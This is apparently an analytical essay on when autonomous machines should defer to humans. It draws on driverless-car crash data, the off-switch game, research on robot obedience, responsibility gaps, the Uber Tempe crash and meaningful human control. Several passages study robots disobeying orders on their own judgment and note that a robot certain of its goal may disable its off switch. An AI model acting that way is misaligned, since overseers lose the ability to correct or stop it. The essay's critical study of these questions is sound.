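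Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that it is unethical to sell driverless cars if they are no safer than human drivers, and that it becomes unethical for people to drive once the cars reduce the risk to third parties. Human drivers would then be the moral equivalent of drunk robots. The risk to third parties is important because pedestrians have not agreed to it, whereas a driver can accept a risk to herself.

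### The 2026 Waymo crash study

Whether machines decide better than people is a factual question, and for driving there is some evidence. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four American urban areas. Per mile, the Waymo cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. The study's crash data run from July 2021 to December 2024, although Engadget attributes a figure of "roughly 65 percent" to the IIHS and says that it covers last year.

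Crash records for self-driving and human-driven cars are hard to compare. During that period, companies had to report even trivial contact to federal regulators, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicate reports and incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They read the remaining 736 reports, from several companies, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about 22 percent of the crashes. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

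| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60 to 75 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The Austin result means little because it is based on two crashes. Together, the results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less than the average driver where they operated. In IIHS's press release for the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

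The study excludes freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars, and it ends well before the construction-zone incidents of 2026. Those incidents would not have counted anyway, since none of the eleven behind the freeway recall caused a collision. Crash rates also leave out failures such as ignoring a police officer, unless they lead to a crash. The study has no rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish the necessary mileage. Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, so Waymo's record shouldn't be generalized to all driverless cars.

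Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, but nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants who could have been injured. No Waymo crash in the study was fatal, but human drivers would have been involved in only about one fatal crash over the same 50 million miles, so it's too early to draw conclusions about deaths.

The comparison includes human drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is a reasonable benchmark for deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but Sparrow and Howard would also need a comparison with careful, sober drivers to show that nobody should drive. The driverless cars also had access to human help, since Waymo's remote staff can advise a car while it keeps control of its own movement.

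Even a perfect crash study would not establish the third premise of the reliability argument. Such a study compares how often cars and people crash over all their driving, but precedence matters only when the two disagree. Suppose a police officer is a worse driver than the car but overrules it only when she sees that it has failed to notice a closed lane. Her overrides would nearly always help, while those of a nervous passenger who grabbed the controls whenever a truck came near would nearly always make things worse. To test the premise, researchers would need to record what happened after people overruled the cars and estimate what would have happened if they had not.

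### Moral competence

The reliability argument concerns human mistakes. Another argument against precedence concerns orders that people should not give at all.

1. If humans always take precedence, a machine must carry out every order from a person with authority over it.
2. People with authority sometimes give seriously wrong orders.
3. A machine could recognise some of these orders and refuse them.
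4. Its refusal would prevent harm that its obedience would cause.
5. So human precedence should have exceptions.

The strongest example against human precedence is an order to fire on civilians. A soldier has a duty to refuse it, and an army that replaced its soldiers with perfectly obedient weapons would lose that check. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) gives an example from a care home, where a resident with a mental condition asks a robot for a knife in the dining room. The paper holds that a robot should "intelligently disobey" a request with harmful implications and suggest an alternative if there is one.

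The knife example also shows why the third premise is doubtful. The resident probably wants to cut up his dinner. The same paper says care systems should respect residents' autonomy, and a robot that refused knives to everyone with a diagnosis would humiliate many people to stop very few from doing harm. Offering to fetch a carer would be better, because it passes the decision to a person who knows the resident.

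The first premise does not distinguish between refusing an order and actively resisting people. A robot that declines to fetch the knife leaves the resident free to get it himself, and anyone can still switch the robot off. A robot that held the drawer shut or disabled its own stop button would be resisting people. Designers can therefore let a robot refuse some commands while people keep the power to veto its actions and shut it down. This reduces the danger considerably but doesn't remove it, because some refusals do harm. For example, a pharmacy robot might withhold an unusually large dose that the patient needs.

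Someone must also decide which orders count as wrongful. If the manufacturer decides, its judgment replaces that of the person present. A government that bought obedient weapons could define "wrongful" to suit itself.

### The off-switch game

Correctability conflicts with reliability, and which should take priority depends partly on how often people and machines make mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem. A robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. The action has some value *U* to the human, positive or negative, and switching off has a value of zero. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but is uncertain what *U* is.

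If the human never errs, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the robot loses nothing by waiting. When the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better than either alternative because her choice gives the robot information it lacked. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better alternative.

For a human who may err, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to wait as

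$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, and 𝔼 stands for the expected, or average, value given the robot's beliefs. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off. The robot should wait when Δ is positive.

For example, the delivery robot might be considering a shortcut through a ward. With probability *p* the ward is quiet, and the shortcut is worth +10. Otherwise a team is treating an emergency there, and the shortcut is worth −20. Staying put is worth 0. The technician has the same probability *e* of misjudging a good shortcut as a bad one. If the robot defers to him, it gains 10 when the shortcut is good and he allows it, and loses 20 when the shortcut is bad and he allows it. The expected value of deferring is therefore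 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*.

| Chance the shortcut is good (*p*) | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | 3 − 17*e* | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |

At *p* = 0.6 the robot's best alternative is to stay put, so even a technician who is wrong four times in ten is worth asking. At *p* = 0.95 the shortcut is probably fine, and asking helps only if the technician is wrong less than about one time in ten. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of this second situation, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

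The numbers support the reliability argument only if the robot's confidence is justified. If the technician errs one time in ten and *p* is 0.95, deferring yields 8.45 and acting yields 8.5, a trivial difference. But if the robot's software estimates 0.95 and the true figure is 0.6, acting yields −2 and deferring yields 4.6. With these stakes, deferring is the better policy if the robot is overconfident by this much in more than about one in 130 cases. A manufacturer would need a lot of evidence to show that such errors are rarer than that.

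A robot can be too uncertain to be useful. A delivery robot that asked about every corridor, for example, would struggle to complete its deliveries. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that excessive uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The example simplifies the original model by fixing the error rate. In the original, the human errs less often when more is at stake, so the technician would be more likely to veto a good shortcut than to allow a disastrous one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original model's assumptions about error and uncertainty typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to any pattern of either.

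### Robots that learn from orders

In the off-switch game, a person can veto a single action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders. She knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. The robot can either follow each order literally or use all her orders so far to estimate what she wants and do what seems best.

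Milli and colleagues measure obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra value the robot produces, on average, compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the person in charge. They prove that if the person sometimes errs and the robot has a correct model of her, the robot's best policy is to disobey sometimes, which produces more value than always obeying. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it also learns more slowly because her orders reveal less.

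This result depends on the robot having a correct model. Suppose the delivery robot's software represents distance and time but not noise. Each night the nurse sends the robot the long way round to avoid waking anyone. The software can't represent her reason, so it treats her orders as mistakes and takes the short route past the sleeping patients. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked something the person cared about obeyed less than it should, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient, and it still outperformed the blindly obedient one.

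Milli and colleagues propose a test for this problem. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, while its software checks how often it would have done what the person asked if it had estimated their preferences from that order alone. A robot that estimates preferences as they recommend should almost always agree with a first order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, a robot with a trial period of ten orders did better than an untested one when its model was missing features, and equally well when it wasn't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

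This is a reasonable compromise between the reliability and correctability arguments, though the test covers only the orders given during the trial. A nurse who worked only day shifts during the trial would never order the quiet route, so the robot would pass the test and then go wrong on its first night.

### What the models leave out

In both models, the robot is already trying to serve the person it works with. Correctability matters most when designers have failed to achieve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that treats its goal as certain has a reason to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. They propose building robots that are uncertain about the goal, but their model provides no way to check that a manufacturer has succeeded.

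The off-switch game also attaches no penalty to waiting, so it doesn't cover split-second cases such as the child in the corridor. In the game, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information it needed and then decide for itself. The technician may also know less than the robot, as when his screen shows only a door frame. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines situations in which the players see only part of what is happening.

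The models leave out legitimacy, which is their most important omission in the case for human precedence. They score only results, so a robot that consulted people ranks no higher than one that ignored them and produced the same value. One could add a bonus for asking. If *p* is 0.95 and the technician errs one time in five, deferring yields 7.4 and acting yields 8.5, so any bonus above 1.1 would make deferring the better choice. But nothing in the model determines how big the bonus should be. People who believe they have a right to a say may also reject any such bonus, because the robot could still ignore them whenever it expected to gain enough. The same objection applies to representing the dignity argument as a bonus.

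Each model also has only one human. In the hospital, somebody had to decide that a clear shortcut was worth +10 and an obstructed emergency −20. If an obstructed emergency counted as −200, acting at once would be worth −0.5 even at *p* = 0.95, and the robot should never take the shortcut without asking. The patient in cardiac arrest and the patient waiting for a painkiller would probably choose different numbers, but neither can change the hospital's numbers in the model.

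## Who is responsible when an autonomous machine does harm

Suppose the hospital replaces its delivery robot with a model that learns. Every night the software records how long each corridor took and adjusts the robot's routes and speeds. One corridor is empty at 4 a.m. for three months, so the robot starts taking it at top speed. A patient on his way to the bathroom steps out in front of it, and the collision breaks his hip. The nurse had only ordered a delivery, the technician was watching other robots, and the programmers did not know the corridor existed.

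A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine does harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible for it. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that a human should stay in control of any machine that can do serious harm. Their argument doesn't depend on whether people or machines make fewer mistakes.

### Blame, liability, answerability and repair

To blame someone is to hold that they deserve criticism or punishment. Blame normally requires that the person acted badly, with some control over what happened and some idea of the danger. Liability is a legal obligation to pay, which a court can impose on a person or company. For some harms, such as those from defective products, it can do so without proof of carelessness. Answerability is the duty to explain what happened to people who have a right to ask. The patient might want to know why the hospital let a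 heavy machine move that fast in a dark corridor. The duty to repair is the duty to put things right, for example by treating the hip, apologising and slowing down the other robots.

Even if nobody is to blame for the accident, somebody may still have to explain it, pay for it or repair the harm. An insurer may have to pay for the patient's hip but have nothing to explain. The only person who can explain the accident may be a programmer who owes him no money. The hospital should treat him even if nobody there did anything wrong.

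### The argument from responsibility

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee what it would do.
2. Some machines that learn do things that nobody could control and foresee.
3. So nobody is responsible for those things.
4. When a machine does serious harm, somebody ought to be responsible.
5. So machines of this kind should not act without a human in control.

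The first three steps come from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible for an act only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The manual may be unwritten, as it is for a candle. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

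A manual can't list behaviour that a machine hasn't learned yet. In one of Matthias's examples, the elevators in an office tower adapt to the building's traffic and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. It isn't an ordinary defect either, because software that learns by trial and error while it works will inevitably make some errors. If the software is a neural network, the programmers can't inspect it for a list of what it has learned and can only test how it behaves.

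Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up autonomous machines. He also thinks human supervision is often impossible because the machine has better information or works too fast. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas with no senior pathologist. A senior pathologist who checked every diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but an area that had one wouldn't need the program. Matthias therefore wants a new way of dealing with the responsibility gap in both morality and law.

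Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, does take the last step, for weapons. He imagines an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried for the aircraft's attack.

Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their grown children do, because a machine that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. They may also have warned the army of the risk. The commanding officer is responsible for a shell that lands off target, and would be responsible for the aircraft too if it were merely unreliable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders don't determine what it does, and punishing him for its choice would be unfair. Sparrow argues that punishing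 the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved people as human suffering does, and he doubts that any machine ever will.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle is too independent for his commander to control fully, but understands too little to be held responsible for what he does. Sparrow argues that sending such an agent to kill fails to respect the enemy, because someone should at least accept responsibility for the decision. He also argues that the families of the dead have a right to know who killed their relatives and why. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to a weapon that makes such cases typical.

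His argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He regarded the autonomous weapons of 2007 as similar to long-range artillery, so the officer remains responsible for their use. The responsibility gap arises only with machines that choose in some stronger sense, which he admits is somewhat mysterious.

### How much foresight responsibility requires

The first premise is ambiguous about what a person has to foresee. A drunk driver can't know which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but people rightly blame him if he does because he knew the kind of danger he was creating. Nyholm (2017) similarly argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that someone who uses a device that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and unpredictable, can be responsible for the harm it does.

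The hospital therefore can't escape blame just by showing that nobody predicted the robot's speed in that corridor at 4 a.m. Anyone could have foreseen that a heavy robot that sets its own speed would eventually encounter a patient in the dark. The manufacturer could have capped its speed near bedrooms.

Matthias anticipates part of this reply, arguing that a statistic about how well most elevators perform is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible for one. This seems hasty, because sellers and buyers can learn from the statistic what risk they are imposing on passengers. If foreseeing the general danger is enough for responsibility, the second premise is true of far fewer cases. It still holds for harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. There may also be nobody to blame when people knew of a small risk and took proper care.

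### Machines as collaborators

Nyholm's main reply is that people have more control than the second premise assumes. He agrees that driverless cars and military robots are agents of a sort, since they pursue goals and follow rules. But people set the goals and supervise the work, so he describes what these machines do as a collaboration with humans in charge. In his analogy, a child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own, but a child who rakes leaves because a parent told her to is working with that parent, even if she does most of the raking. Similarly, if an adult gets a child to help rob a bank, the adult is responsible even if the child carries the gun.

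Several people often collaborate with one machine, so Nyholm thinks the difficult question is which of them is most responsible. He suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and job roles matter too. In 2016, Google accepted some responsibility after one of its test cars hit a bus. Google monitored the cars and updated their software. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that year, killing the man in the Tesla, the company said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks Tesla's answer makes sense if the driver really is supervising.

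The bank robbery makes these cases look easier than they are, because the adult wanted the robbery, while the hospital never wanted the robot to hit anyone. A closer comparison is a child who swings her rake into a passer-by. The parent's blame depends on whether he should have expected this and could have stepped in, so the first premise still matters. Nyholm is more persuasive about answerability. Whoever put the robot to work owes an explanation for what it did, however independently it behaved. Nyholm also concedes that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of a machine and couldn't switch it off.

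### Whether a gap is harmful

The philosopher Peter Königs questions the fourth premise, arguing that people who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when the gaps occur or why they would be bad. People already live with harm that is nobody's fault. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a long signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. If learning robots halved injuries in hospital corridors, but a few of the remaining injuries were nobody's fault, most patients would presumably accept that.

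Compensation is the easiest part to deal with. Nyholm describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that everyone who uses automated cars should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. A similar fund could pay for the broken hip. But it would not satisfy relatives who want someone punished, a problem John Danaher calls a retribution gap. The wish to punish doesn't justify punishing a person who did nothing wrong, but it is a reason to worry about who will be blamed when nobody deserves it.

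Sparrow's case is harder to dismiss than the broken hip, because his aircraft kills people deliberately. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with him that somebody must be responsible for every action in a war, but they reject the first premise. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robots do. That person would have to answer to the families, and would have a strong motive to keep bad weapons out of use. But the agreement may not make the person blameworthy, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence doesn't become guilty of his crime.

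Other replies turn on the word "responsible". Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap, because holding someone responsible takes several forms and some of them remain possible when others don't fit. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that there are gaps, and distinguish four:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame or punishment for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain the machine's behaviour to those it affected.
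- In a public accountability gap, officials can't explain to the public a decision that they made with a machine's help.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use the machine don't know about, or don't act on, their duty to prevent harm.

These gaps have different causes, so each needs its own remedy. A readable record of why the software raised the robot's speed would help the hospital explain itself to the patient, but it wouldn't make anyone culpable. Training engineers to think about patients might prevent future accidents, but it wouldn't explain one that had already happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as the overall remedy.

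I find this more useful than Tigard's reply or Königs's, because it tells a hospital what to fix.

### Moral crumple zones

The last step of the argument from responsibility assumes that a human in control would be responsible. Suppose that after the accident the hospital makes the technician approve every fast run down a corridor. He gets hundreds of requests a night and has two seconds for each. The robot then hits another patient on a run that he is recorded as approving. The hospital can now blame him, but he had hardly more control over this collision than over the first.

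The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for human operators who take the blame for a system over which they had little control. Their taking the blame protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Sparrow also doubted that human oversight settles who is responsible. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire but rely on a computer to sort radar signals into friends and enemies. If the computer is wrong, it's unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the result. Sparrow expected armies to drop human approval eventually, because it slows a weapon down and needs a radio link that the enemy can attack.

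### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. The table shows what the software recorded over the next few seconds, as given in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

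| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
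| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | No change | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

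The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still or moving along a lane.

Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the software didn't warn the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

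The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. One reason was that the brakes had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent one. Volvo, which had an interest in the result, later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 0.2 seconds for Uber's alarm. Its brakes would have avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

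Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 percent of the time looking toward the bottom of the centre console, and she had looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. But the tablet recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash, and the NTSB found from phone records that her phone was streaming a television show. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

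The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. The company had removed the second employee from each test car. It had cameras that showed whether drivers were watching the road but rarely checked the recordings, and it did too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment.

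In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that it made no sense to name Vasquez as the cause and Uber as a mere contributor, because the repeated trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable. Under its rules, the NTSB does not assign blame, but the phrase "probable cause" makes this easy to forget.

In March 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. When Insurance Journal (2019) reported on the investigation that November, the county attorney had still not decided whether to charge the driver. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the driver, Vasquez, for negligent homicide, and nobody else faced criminal charges. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

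Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could have braked at any time, and would have seen a reason to if she had been looking, so it seems fair to blame her in part. But the people who decided to delay the braking, not to account for jaywalkers, and to have one driver per car also had control, and they had much more time to think. Jaywalking is common, so Tempe was not the kind of gap Matthias described, in which a machine learns something nobody could have foreseen. Several people could have prevented the death, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

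Vasquez's presence in the car did little to meet the other kinds of responsibility. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and the explanation for why the car hadn't braked came from Uber's data rather than her account. Uber also made most of the repairs. It removed the one-second delay, let Volvo's safety systems run alongside its own software, put a second person back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention as they drove. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

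### An experiment on overseers' sense of responsibility

Designers can help an overseer by having software rule out dangerous choices. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes overseers feel less responsible when something goes wrong. Of 280 people recruited online, 274 remained after data checks. Each participant watched ten videos of a delivery drone that got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

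Faas and colleagues randomly divided participants into four groups. One group could choose any of six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it rated as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. A correct action was always available in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

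People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but it reports a test statistic, *H*, that measures how far the groups' rankings differ. Dividing *H* by one less than the number of participants gives the share of the variation in rankings that the number of available actions accounts for.

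| Outcome | *H* | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Own causal role in the crash | 58.58 | 21% |
| Own knowledge of why it happened | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |
| Accuracy in the first nine rounds | 128.88 | 47% |
| Time taken to decide | 28.79 | 11% |

The effect on people's own sense of responsibility is large. Faas and colleagues had planned the study to detect a medium effect, about 6 percent on a similar scale. The result for the AI is less certain, because they state in the abstract that participants' judgments of it did not change between groups but report in the results section a small but significant difference between having one action and having six. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly, so when participants felt less responsible, they did not clearly shift the responsibility to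 the developer.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as she still has a meaningful choice. The last round makes me doubt this. Every action in that round led to a crash, so participants with six options had no more power to save the drone than participants with one, yet they felt more responsible. They were responding to the appearance of a choice, which a company could create by giving its overseers several useless buttons. Faas and colleagues themselves warn against such pseudo-choices.

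The study also has the usual limits of an online simulation, since no real drone crashed and the participants weren't professional overseers. They judged only themselves, and a jury might blame an overseer who had one button just as much as one who had six.

The accuracy results weaken the case for closing a responsibility gap by adding a person. Participants did better only when the AI left them a single action, which they could reject but almost never did, so the overseer in that group contributed little beyond a click. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight of such a system. If the person can't improve the decision and can't fairly take the blame for it, a rule that puts her there mainly gives the company a moral crumple zone.

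## What makes human control meaningful

An overseer who can only click on the one option a machine gives her controls very little. People who want overseers to have more control often call for "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. They add that it still has no universally accepted definition, although people now apply it to cars and medicine as well as weapons.

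In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give what they describe as the first full philosophical account of meaningful human control. They propose two conditions, and a machine that fails either one is not under such control, even if a person is operating it. The tracking condition requires the machine to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the machine and their own moral role in what it does.

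### Guidance control

Both conditions come from a theory about ordinary human actions. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people need guidance control over an action to be responsible for it. Guidance control has two requirements. First, the process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it would register a strong reason to do otherwise and produce a different action. Second, the process must be the person's own.

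A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see somebody collapse in the street, know that he should help, and still be unable to go outside. His decision process doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but her decision process isn't her own. By contrast, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin, so she can't blame it for the result.

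This theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. If responsibility required a special human power to escape causes, people might lose responsibility with every decision they delegated to a machine. For Fischer and Ravizza, responsibility depends on how the process that leads to an action responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this process can extend beyond one person's mind to equipment and other people. When a hospital delivers medicines by robot, for example, the robot is part of the process by which the hospital acts.

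### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick thought that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a drone's software reports whether there are children near a target. It tracks the presence of children if two statements are true:

- If children were there, the software would report them.
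- If no children were there, the software would not report any.

These statements cover situations that haven't happened, so a good record can't establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and got new pictures right every time. But it was only checking for snow, which was behind most of the wolves and not the huskies, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a delivery robot could slow down near patients for years because the wards have blue floors, then hit a patient in a corridor with a grey floor.

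The machine must track reasons as well as facts. If a commander would call off a drone attack on learning that there are children near the target, the drone must change course when children appear. Probabilistic software can meet this condition, but someone has to set a reasonable reliability threshold.

The human reasons that a machine responds to can come from designers, legislators or others less directly involved, rather than the person at the controls. A car that prevents its driver from speeding to get home sooner still responds to the public's reasons for having a speed limit.

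### Tracing

Moral philosophers use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash even if he was too drunk to control the car when it happened. His responsibility goes back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to the many people who design, buy and use a machine. At least one of them must be able to understand what the machine can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

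The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders are responsible for how it is used. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they had too little training. Nobody meets the tracing condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

Tracing is also meant to prevent harm, since someone who knows that a machine is dangerous and that others will hold her responsible for it has a motive to fix it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think users should check in advance whether a machine will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. For example, the nurse at the blocked doorway could have asked how to release the robot's brakes before the emergency happened.

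### A hand on the wheel

An imaginary driver-assistance system keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, and sounds an alarm if the driver takes both hands off the wheel. Its engineers programmed it to ignore stationary objects at high speed so that it wouldn't brake for every road sign. They put a warning about this in the manual, which the driver hasn't read. The salesman told her that the car practically drives itself. One evening she is resting a hand on the wheel and thinking about work when the car approaches a lorry that has broken down in its lane.

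Everyone involved has a strong reason to want the car to stop, but the software doesn't respond to that reason. It would have slowed down for a moving lorry, so it responds to movement rather than danger. The driver is also part of the system and could make up for the defect if she noticed the lorry in time. But she expects the car to brake and reacts late, so the car and driver together fail the tracking condition.

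It also fails the tracing condition. The engineers understood the limitation but left responsibility to the driver, who accepted it without knowing about the limitation. The alarm made sure that her hand was on the wheel, which solved neither problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would want psychological evidence that drivers can do a task like this, and are motivated to, before they are given it. They also suggest better training and licensing.

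Suppose a driverless shuttle runs between a railway station and a hospital at 15 miles an hour. Its software can't tell a child from a suitcase, but it stops for both. The safety manager knows this, so she had the operator fence off the lane and cap the speed. She can take the shuttle out of service, and she accepts that people will blame her if it hurts someone. This can meet both conditions without a driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise argue that separate lanes can keep a vehicle under meaningful human control even if it couldn't cope safely with pedestrians.

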